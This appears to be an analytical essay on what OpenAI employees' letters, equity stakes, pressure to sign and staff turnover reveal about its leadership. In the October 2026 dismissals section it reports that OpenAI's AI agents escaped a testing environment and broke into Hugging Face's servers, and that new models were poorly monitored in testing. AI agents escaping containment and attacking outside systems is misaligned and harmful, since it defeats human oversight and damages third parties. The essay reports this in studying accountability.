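These accusers' accounts are not fully independent. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all described the safety review that Altman allegedly said was unnecessary, but Sutskever knew of it only through Murati, and McCauley had received Sutskever's memo. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. He admitted that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. His and McCauley's testimony about the review may therefore add little to Murati's.

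Other complaints do not depend on Murati. The directors knew first-hand that nobody had told them in advance about ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about releasing it without any communication with the board. However, she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Before the trial, a New Yorker investigation described memos by several OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic. The reporters called them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

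Altman denied the accusation. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion" with the old board, but said he had not been trying to deceive it and felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman did business with would think he had misled them, Altman said he could not answer for others.

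His explanation fits some incidents better than others. A busy chief executive might not think to mention a launch that he expected to be minor. A misunderstanding about whether a committee had approved one change or three seems less likely, though he may have been repeating someone else's error. Based on the testimony as a whole, the directors more likely than not had real grounds for their complaint about candour. Whether Altman meant to deceive them is much less certain, and no neutral investigator has published findings on either question.

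On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. They concluded that Musk had brought his two main claims, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, after the deadline set by the statute of limitations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They therefore did not decide whether those claims had merit, and had no need to consider whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

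Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) stressed that the jury had not ruled on the merits. According to devtake, the cut-off dates for Musk's claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so it would not have settled whether Altman had misled his directors.

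## How far does money explain staying and defending?

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff were weeks away from a chance to sell their equity. A month earlier, Tan, Ludlow and Miller (2023) had reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* that the company was negotiating a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion. Staff held profit units, which are rights to part of OpenAI's future profits. In a tender offer that ended earlier in 2023, investors had bought such units at a price that implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion, according to The Information. Units worth $1 million in that sale would have fetched nearly $3.2 million in the new one.

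The dismissal put the new sale in doubt. The Information reported that Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the sale, had reached the final stages and could have finished as soon as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. That night the sale looked safe again, while staff worked to bring back Altman and Brockman. It must have looked doubtful again by Monday morning, after Microsoft announced it was hiring both men.

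Altman's return revived the sale. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more, according to The Information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported that staff had an extra month to decide whether to take part. The sale closed in February 2024 at the original valuation, according to Gulf News. If OpenAI's 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, but former employees and other investors could sell too.

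### What one employee stood to gain

A hypothetical employee has units worth $3 million at the tender price, of which $2 million have vested. In this example, the units keep their value if the board brings Altman back. If the board refuses, most of the staff leave and the units fall to a tenth of that price. Microsoft gives anyone who joins it new equity that fully replaces the unvested $1 million.

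| What the employee does | Equity if the board gives way | Equity if the board refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, and moves to Microsoft if the board refuses | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Does not sign, but moves to Microsoft if the board refuses | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Stays at OpenAI whatever happens, having signed or not | $3.0 million | $0.3 million |
| Resigns at once for a job that brings no new equity | $2.0 million | $0.2 million |

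Resigning at once is the worst choice in both columns. Signing matters only because it makes the board more likely to give way. It doesn't change any of the amounts, because Microsoft's offer was open to everyone. Suppose the board has a 25% chance of giving way without a letter and a 75% chance if nearly everyone signs. The letter is then worth $900,000 to an employee who would move to Microsoft (half of the $1.8 million difference between the columns) and $1.35 million to one who would stay.

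These figures were the same whether or not Altman had misled the board. An employee who thought him a liar had the same financial reason to want the letter to succeed as one who admired him. Even one who expected a dishonest chief executive to ruin the company eventually could sell before that happened, because the tender offer would pay out within weeks at a price outside investors had agreed to.

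But the $900,000 comes to only about $1,300 for each of the 700 signatures. A purely selfish employee could have left the signing to colleagues and collected the same money. Money is therefore a better explanation for why staff wanted the letter to succeed than for why nearly all of them signed it, although even a small gain may be enough when signing has almost no downside.

Cash from the sale cannot have been the direct motive for many of the signers. OpenAI had about 400 employees when the previous tender offer ended and about 770 in November, so at least 370 had been there for less than a year. Under a standard twelve-month cliff, they had no vested units to sell. Even if all 23 people who had not signed by Monday night were recent hires, 94% of the recent hires signed. They still had a financial motive, since their grants would be worth little if OpenAI collapsed, but any payout was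 further away.

Money can make the letter weak evidence even if it isn't everyone's motive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that some employees sign for the money whatever they think. The rest sign only if they believe the chief executive behaved well, and 80% of them believe this if he did, compared with 40% if he did not. If nobody signs for money, one employee's signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If half the staff do, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. If nine in ten do, it is 0.98 / 0.94, or about 1.04, which makes the signature almost useless as evidence about his conduct.

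### When equity binds most

Equity gives employees the most incentive to stay just before a date that brings them money, such as the end of a vesting cliff, a tender offer or a stock-market listing. An outsider learns very little about the lab's conduct from seeing that someone still works there the month before.

An employer can also time a dismissal around vesting dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had refused to sign the staff letter, has said that OpenAI dismissed him just before his vesting cliff, with close to $1 million in equity at stake. According to Zvi, the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. This is his account. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

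Vested equity can also keep people waiting if they cannot sell it. Fortune reported that in late 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share, but only from people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier. An employee whose grant dated from January 2023 missed that sale by a few weeks and had to hope for another.

Once employees have sold shares, the effect reverses. Someone with $5 million in the bank can afford to resign or be dismissed, and keeps the money even if the company's value later falls. Silence in the months after a tender offer is therefore better evidence about a lab than silence in the months before, at least from staff who were able to sell.

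### The exit papers

Until 2024, OpenAI discouraged departing staff from criticising it by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company, and that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he did not sign. The news site Vox exposed the practice in May.

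The clause greatly increased the cost of speaking out. An employee who resigned with half of a $4 million grant vested and refused to sign stood to lose the full $4 million, not only the unvested half. An outsider who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they had none or had signed away the right to make them.

The papers probably had less effect on people who were still at OpenAI. The clause could not have been a reason to stay for staff who had not heard of it, and Kokotajlo said he learned the terms as he left. Staff who did know about it had one more reason not to plan a resignation in public protest.

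OpenAI promised to change its policies, and Kokotajlo welcomed the promise. Zvi objected that the company had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the clauses, which is weaker than revoking them. In June 2024 OpenAI also changed its rules for share sales to treat former staff equally, according to a headline listed by TenderOffer.co, a site that tracks such sales. Former employees gain little from keeping vested equity if they cannot sell it. The same month, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking companies not to punish criticism about risk "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The request did not cover unvested equity, so a company could accept it and still leave current staff with a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

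### What staff have at stake in 2026

Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake than OpenAI's had in 2023. They held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the day the company listed, which made the staff's holdings worth more than $270 billion.

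The average of about $44 million per employee, calculated from the $83 price, is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Cameron relays an estimate that up to 2,800 of roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, which would mean the median employee held about $10 million or less. If news of misconduct cut the closing price by a tenth, that employee would lose up to about $1 million, and the staff as a whole would lose about $28 billion. Employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), so most of their wealth still depended on the later share price.

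OpenAI has not yet gone public. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). According to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from a September target of at least $1.4 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), published on 4 December, describes a memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure.

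Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $7 billion of shares in the summer of 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李's article *IPO前再套现* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Two earlier sales bring the total to more than $15 billion. A long-serving employee may be rich enough to speak freely, while a recent hire may own nothing they can sell before OpenAI goes public. Both have a reason to delay public criticism, since it could lower a valuation that investors already doubt if they voiced it this winter, but the recent hire's silence is weaker evidence than the long-serving employee's.

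### Do employees with more equity keep quieter?

A financial motive for silence doesn't prove that money kept anyone quiet. Researchers have looked for this effect in false financial reporting, some of which lawsuits eventually expose. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options granted to ordinary staff rather than top executives. Misreporting usually overstates a company's performance and so raises its share price, so employees with options stand to gain if it continues.

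The researchers took their cases from a Stanford database of class actions, which are lawsuits brought on behalf of many shareholders. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016) describes the sample as 784 cases at 663 firms, filed between 1996 and 2011 and covering 1,243 years of alleged violations. The comparison group was every firm without an alleged violation in a large database of executive pay. Posner (2016), a legal commentator, reported the main averages.

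| Firms and period | Options granted to rank and file, as a share of all the firm's shares |
|---|---|
| Control firms | 1.62% |
| Accused firms, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused firms, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Accused firms, after discovery | 1.67% |
| During the violation, firms with a whistleblower | 1.37% |
| During the violation, firms without one | 2.44% |

Accused firms granted more options than control firms, and granted more during the violation than before or after it. Those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more than those with one. Employees' total holdings were 6.14% of the firm's shares at firms without a whistleblower and 3.47% at those with one. Rajgopal favours the explanation that companies "compensate you for not speaking up."

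The last two rows of the table are both below the 2.49% average for all accused firms, which is impossible if the figures come from the same sample and method. The two comparisons must differ slightly, so combining them would be misleading.

In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues also called it "circumstantial", because they could not observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet.

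Other explanations are possible. A big company has more people who might blow the whistle, and it may also grant options over a smaller percentage of its shares, so size alone could link small grants with whistleblowing. Comparing accused firms with themselves in other years removes differences that stay constant, but firms may have granted more options while misreporting because the high share price made options an attractive way to pay people. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) also concludes that monitors watch financial reporting more closely when ordinary staff receive substantial equity. If so, generous firms may be more likely to get caught, which would make accused firms look generous even if none of them used options to buy silence.

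The study is therefore moderate evidence that equity discourages whistleblowing, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. It also covers accounting violations at firms that somebody accused, whereas an AI lab's staff may worry about conduct that breaks no accounting rule, and they can hold much larger stakes.

Only about 10% of the accused companies in the same research had a whistleblower, according to Morris (2017), *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*. If all the accusations were true and well-behaved firms never had whistleblowers, the absence of one would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, in favor of good conduct. That would raise an observer's belief in good conduct from 50% to 53%. The real ratio is probably closer to 1, because firms that nobody caught probably had even fewer whistleblowers.

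### Do owners want misconduct stopped early?

In theory, equity could have the opposite effect, because employees who own part of a company lose money if misconduct damages it and so should want it stopped while the damage is small. The working paper *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument for executives paid in stock, but cites several findings against it, including those of Call and colleagues.

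Whether the argument works depends on when the owner can sell. An owner gains financially by speaking now if

chance that the harm surfaces before they sell × later fall in price > fall in price from speaking now

Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares and knows of a problem at the lab. Exposing it today would cut the share price by 10%, costing the employee $1 million. If the problem grows and surfaces later, the price would fall by 40%. If the employee can sell everything next month, and the chance of the problem surfacing before then is 5%, silence costs an expected $200,000. If they must hold the shares for two years and the chance is 60%, silence costs an expected $2.4 million, so speaking is the better financial choice. Restrictions on selling can therefore give staff a reason to care about the lab's longer-term conduct, even though they also make staff reluctant to leave.

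The argument is strongest for harm that will surface soon and lower the share price, such as false accounts that an auditor is about to check or security weak enough to make theft likely. Even then, an employee who speaks out risks their job and unvested equity, while colleagues who keep quiet benefit equally from an early correction. An owner would also rather have the problem fixed privately so that the price doesn't fall, and outsiders would then hear nothing about it.

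Employees may not be able to force a correction either. At Anthropic, a company formed by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The special shares Anthropic created for employees carry votes only on limited matters. Raising a problem internally may also backfire. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI, a problem an owner should want fixed, and shared it with the board after a serious incident. By his account, OpenAI gave him a formal warning and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

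The argument fails for much of a lab's conduct because the harm may never lower the share price. A chief executive can mislead the board for years while the company's value rises. Breaking a safety commitment may bring a product to market sooner, which profits the owners but puts the public at risk. In November 2023, the threat to the $86 billion valuation came from the board's dismissal of Altman, not from anything he had told the directors. Staff who considered only their financial stake would have wanted him back even if they believed the board's charge against him.

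## How far do pressure and fear explain it?

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to hope that the letter of November 2023 would succeed, but little financial reason to sign it themselves. Nearly all of them signed anyway. Many presumably meant it, but others may have signed because colleagues and managers would have noticed if they hadn't.

### Support that people do not feel

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for when social or professional pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold. It distorts the apparent level of support more than silence does, because a doubter who signs a letter of support is counted as a supporter, while one who keeps quiet is only missing from the count of critics.

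Kuran set out the theory in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People deciding what to say in public care about the outcome, how others will treat them, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. In a large group, one person's statement seldom changes the outcome, so they mostly choose between reputation and self-expression. An OpenAI employee who distrusted Altman could sign the letter and feel a little dishonest, or refuse and risk angering colleagues who thought their jobs and shares depended on it. Employees who refused also risked Altman coming back and finding out.

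People who feign support also mislead each other. If every doubter signs, each sees hundreds of apparent admirers and concludes that hardly anyone shares the doubt. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised even their opponents, who had not known how many people agreed with them.

### Ten employees and one letter

In his 1978 article *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a group's behaviour can depend on one or two of its members. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, so someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has.

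Suppose each of ten employees will sign a letter only after a certain number of colleagues have signed. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the employee with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed. But if the second employee is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead of 1, nobody is willing to sign after the first employee, and the letter ends with one name.

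| Thresholds of the ten employees | Change | Final signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | none | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | one person moves from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | one person moves from 5 to 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | one person moves from 9 to 10 | 9 |

The average threshold is 4.5 in the first row and 4.6 in all the others. An outsider who saw ten names would probably think the whole office was devoted to the boss, and one who saw a single name would think only one employee was. Yet nine of the ten employees have the same threshold in both cases, and the tenth's is only slightly different. In Granovetter's own example, a hundred people riot under one set of thresholds, but under an almost identical set one person breaks a window while the rest look on.

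An employee's threshold depends on more than their opinion of the boss. It may be low because of admiration, friendship or recklessness, and high because of doubt, shyness or a dislike of petitions. Suppose the five employees with the lowest thresholds trust the boss and the other five don't. In the first row, five people sign a letter they don't believe in. In the second row, four people who trust the boss never sign. Half the office trusts the boss in both cases, so ten signatures overstate the boss's support and one understates it.

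### How the November list filled up

At OpenAI, some people acted before there was a list of signatures. Brockman resigned on the Friday. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit in solidarity that day. They must have needed few or no others to act first. By Monday morning, an undecided employee could see that hundreds of colleagues had signed, beginning with Murati.

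Staff also followed the number of signatures as it rose. The Decoder (2023) took its figure of about 650 from a Twitter post by Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, and later updated it to 730. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, a second-hand summary of Brockman's account, reports that so many people tried to sign that Google Docs briefly crashed. If that is right, employees were signing a shared document and could probably watch one another's names appear. Brockman also described staff packing into back gardens around the San Francisco Bay Area to make speeches about what to do next.

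As more employees signed, it became easier for a manager to identify those who had not. Before dawn, when the list had 505 names, 265 employees, about a third of the company, had not signed, and most of them could have been asleep. At 700 names there were 70 left, and by the evening, at 747, there were 23. Employees who hesitated until Monday afternoon therefore had more to fear from abstaining, while the growing list also made signing safer.

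It is also unclear who started the letter. A reporter for Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. Those investors risked losing their entire investment if Altman stayed at Microsoft. The claim rests on one reporter's unnamed sources, and helping to draft a letter isn't the same as pressuring people to sign it. But if the claim is true, the letter's wording is a poorer guide to what employees thought, since some of it may have come from outside the company.

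On the day of the revolt, Maginative read it as a sign of the "goodwill and faith" Altman had inspired in his team. That may well have been true of the people who signed first, but later signers would probably have joined whether or not they felt the same way.

### The evidence of pressure

There is little direct evidence that anyone felt pressure to sign. Citing Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff, Sohail writes that some employees felt pressured to sign and adds that they had no cult-like attachment to Altman. These sources are anonymous, and it isn't known how many there were, who pressured them or what they feared would happen if they refused.

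The best-known named witness is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Sutskever and Leike's superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not signed the letter "despite pressure to do so". He didn't say who had pressured him or how. He agreed with the letter's main demand, that the board should resign, so colleagues may have pressed him because his name was missing rather than because he had sided with the board.

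OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, a company lawyer first questioned him about his views on AI progress and security, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done "during the OpenAI board events". The company then searched his files and told staff that it had dismissed him for leaking. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also recounts.

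OpenAI also told him that he had not been forthcoming during its investigation, because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, and that it disliked how he had discussed policy with outsiders. Almost all of this, including the company's side, comes from Aschenbrenner. Zvi, who found his story alarming, warned readers that it was only one side and that nobody could tell what was missing from it. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

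Even if his account is fully accurate, it doesn't show that OpenAI punished him for refusing to sign. He said the company told him that the decisive factor was his earlier warning over the security memo, and he conceded that he had probably been annoying at times. He had also been promoted a few months before his dismissal. He didn't say exactly when, but if the promotion came after November, his refusal had not yet counted against him. The questions about loyalty and the board events are more troubling, because they suggest that five months after those events someone at OpenAI still thought it worth asking which side an employee had been on.

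Little is known about the other people who didn't sign. Patel suggested there had been about eight, and Aschenbrenner agreed there were not many. That could be consistent with the 23 signatures missing on Monday night, if some people signed later. Aschenbrenner thought the two most senior were Jan Leike and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and both had left by the time he spoke. Karpathy wrote when he left in February 2024 that no particular event or drama had prompted it. Leike, who resigned in May, wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities.

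The three best-known non-signers were all gone within about six months, but they aren't a random sample. Aschenbrenner became known as a non-signer largely because he talked about his dismissal, and he named the other two because they were senior. Their departures therefore can't be judged like those of three employees picked at random, who would all go only one time in a thousand if a tenth of staff left in any six months. The other non-signers may still be working happily at OpenAI. Signers left as well, including Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati that September.

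Zvi argued that if OpenAI froze out everyone who had refused to sign, many employees probably signed to protect themselves, and the figure of 95% support would be meaningless. His argument also requires that employees expected reprisals when they signed in November 2023, because nothing that happened to non-signers in 2024 could have influenced them. Later reprisals would show only that such fears had been reasonable. The departures could have more effect on the next letter of this kind, because staff will remember what happened to the people who didn't sign the last one.

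Employees may also remember that Aschenbrenner prospered after his dismissal. Fortune (2025) reports that he published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI two months later and then built a hedge fund on its ideas. But an employee without his reputation or contacts could not count on doing as well.

### How many opinions are 747 signatures worth?

Statisticians who run surveys face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household or village. Neighbours tend to answer alike, so a hundred of them reveal less about a country than a hundred strangers would. To correct for this, statisticians calculate how many independent answers the related ones are worth:

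effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two of them. For the letter, r measures how much more alike two employees' decisions were than Altman's actual conduct can explain. It is 0 if they decided independently and 1 if they were certain to decide the same way.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If each person's decision has variance v, the average of m independent decisions has variance v/m. The average of n correlated decisions has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, which is larger than v/n because each decision shares some of its variation with the other n − 1. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

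With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 747 signatures are equivalent to about ten independent ones: 747 / (1 + 746 × 0.1) = 747 / 75.6.

| Correlation between employees | 505 signatures are worth | 747 signatures are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505 | 747 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody has measured the correlation at OpenAI, but 0.1 is not high. If an employee has a 50% chance of signing, a correlation of 0.1 means that the chance rises to 55% once a particular colleague has signed. OpenAI's staff had so much in common that the true figure may well have been higher. At 0.1, the effective number of independent signers cannot exceed ten, however many people sign, and the 242 employees who signed after the first 505 added only about a twentieth as much information as one independent person.

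Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one independent signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Multiplying 747 such ratios together would make good conduct virtually certain. Multiplying ten gives about 2.6, which raises a belief in good conduct from 50% to 72%. This conversion is rough, and 1.1 is probably generous, because most signers knew almost nothing about what Altman had told the board.

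### The dismissals of October 2026

Fear of dismissal became a public issue at OpenAI three years later. In July 2026 a swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the attack. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

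A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and discussed their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Until then, they wrote, staff had been able to disagree openly and had been encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people dismissed, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

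OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

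NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives more detail on what the three said they had been told. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Balesni said he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In the letter, she wrote that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and had reported her accidental click within minutes. All three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on a new model design that might be harder to monitor.

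Later reports added details without settling the dispute. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Someone passing on secrets might use that setting, but so might anyone who values privacy. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The company therefore had a reason to worry about leaks apart from any wish to silence critics. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Twenty House Democrats asked it to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

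### Why silence means less afterwards

A safety researcher still at OpenAI who has a concern about a new model might have raised it with METR in September and thought of that as part of her job. In October she knows that three colleagues have lost their jobs, but not exactly why. Either they broke a rule whose limits she can't be sure of, as OpenAI says, or they lost their jobs just for talking to outsiders, as they say. In both cases it is safer for her to say less, and Wang's public warning to the remaining staff that "you could be next" can only have made her feel that more strongly.

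Invented figures can illustrate how this changes the evidence. Suppose that before the dismissals there was a 50% chance that someone would complain publicly in a given period if the lab was behaving badly, and a 5% chance if it was behaving well. Afterwards, fear cuts both chances to a fifth of what they were, or 10% and 1%.

| | Complaint if conduct is good | Complaint if conduct is bad | Belief in good conduct after silence | Belief after a complaint |
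|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissals | 5% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| After the dismissals | 1% | 10% | 52% | 9% |

An observer who starts at 50% now learns almost nothing from silence, which used to be somewhat informative. A complaint is as informative as before, because fear has discouraged groundless complaints as much as justified ones. The calculation depends only on whether the remaining staff have become more afraid to speak, not on why OpenAI dismissed the three.

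The reason for the dismissals does matter when judging them. If OpenAI removed people for working with outside evaluators, the dismissals are direct evidence of bad conduct. If it removed people for leaking model designs, the dismissals are compatible with good conduct, though employees' silence afterward is still weaker evidence.

Under Granovetter's model, the drop in complaints could be steep. An employee may be willing to complain publicly only after two colleagues have. If the dismissals make a few people wait for one more colleague to speak first, a chain of complaints that would once have drawn in dozens may stop at the first, even though just as many people are worried. An engineer on a consumer app had little to tell outside safety groups such as METR anyway, so the effect is probably strongest among staff who work with those groups. These staff also know the most about the risks.

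OpenAI could undo some of the damage by stating clearly what employees may discuss with outsiders, as the three researchers asked it to. A researcher who knew the exact limits could speak freely within them, and outsiders could infer more from her silence.

Even before October, public silence was an imperfect guide to whether employees were worried. In their letter, the House members cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

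### When the agreement is real

If all ten employees in the imaginary office had a threshold of 0, the letter would also end up with ten names. An observer would therefore expect near-unanimity whether employees sincerely agree or are under pressure. Anyone who thinks pressure produced it needs further evidence, such as a threat from a manager, signers who later admit they didn't mean it, or a gap between what people sign by name and what they support anonymously.

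The evidence that employees were pressured to sign the 2023 letter consists of some anonymous accounts, one named employee who refused, and the way signatures accumulated. No manager is known to have threatened anyone. Press accounts of the trial don't report Sutskever, Murati or Rosie Campbell saying that colleagues pressured them to sign. Pressure would have been a convenient excuse, especially for Sutskever, who had to explain why he demanded the return of a man he had just voted to dismiss. All three instead spoke of their fear for the company. Sutskever and Murati were perhaps too senior for colleagues to intimidate, but Campbell was not.

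Pressure also doesn't explain the early signatures well. An employee who signed at three in the morning was probably joining a minority and defying the directors, who still controlled the company and had just dismissed its chief executive. A close-knit team can pressure its members at any hour, but a person who hadn't signed by then didn't stand out. Even if all 242 later signers acted only out of fear, 505 people, or two thirds of the staff, had signed before not signing would have stood out. Pressure probably made a large majority nearly unanimous, but it is unlikely to have created that majority.

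The claim that OpenAI's staff became afraid to speak in 2026 needs the same caution. It comes from three former employees who have a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a measure of how much less their former colleagues now say. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, so at least some staff were willing to speak out before the dismissals. Still, three abrupt dismissals on a safety team probably had some effect on their teammates.

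Sincere opinions can also be correlated. If all 747 signers were sincere but relied on the same few messages, they could all have made the same mistake, and their signatures would still provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent opinions.

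## Who is missing when only the remaining staff are counted?

When critics leave a lab faster than supporters do, survivorship bias makes the remaining staff look more loyal, even if nobody pressures them and nobody changes their mind.

Imagine a lab with 100 employees, of whom 70 support the leadership and 30 are critical of it. Within a year, 20 of the critics and 7 of the supporters leave. Of the 73 people who remain, 63 are supporters. Support has risen from 70% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind and the leaders behave as they did before.

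The lab then hires 27 people to replace those who left. The new hires knew the lab's reputation when they chose it, and most people who disliked what they had heard applied elsewhere. If 26 of the 27 support the leadership, support among staff rises again, to 89%. A second year of departures at the same rates raises it to 95%.

| Stage | Supporters | Critics | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 30 | 70% |
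| After the first year's departures | 63 | 10 | 86% |
| After 27 new hires | 89 | 11 | 89% |
| After the second year's departures | 80 | 4 | 95% |

The effect of departures depends on how likely each group is to stay:

odds of support among those who stay = odds beforehand × share of supporters who stay / share of critics who stay

With support at 70% initially, and 90% of supporters but only a third of critics staying through the first year, the remaining staff include 6.3 supporters for every critic, which raises support to 86%. If both groups had left at the same rate, support would have stayed at 70%, even if half the staff had gone.

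The rise to 86% might be a bad sign, though a manager could present it as proof that the leaders had won people over. If the critics left because of how the leaders behaved, worse behaviour would have driven out more of them and made the figure among those who stayed even higher.

### Applying, hiring and leaving

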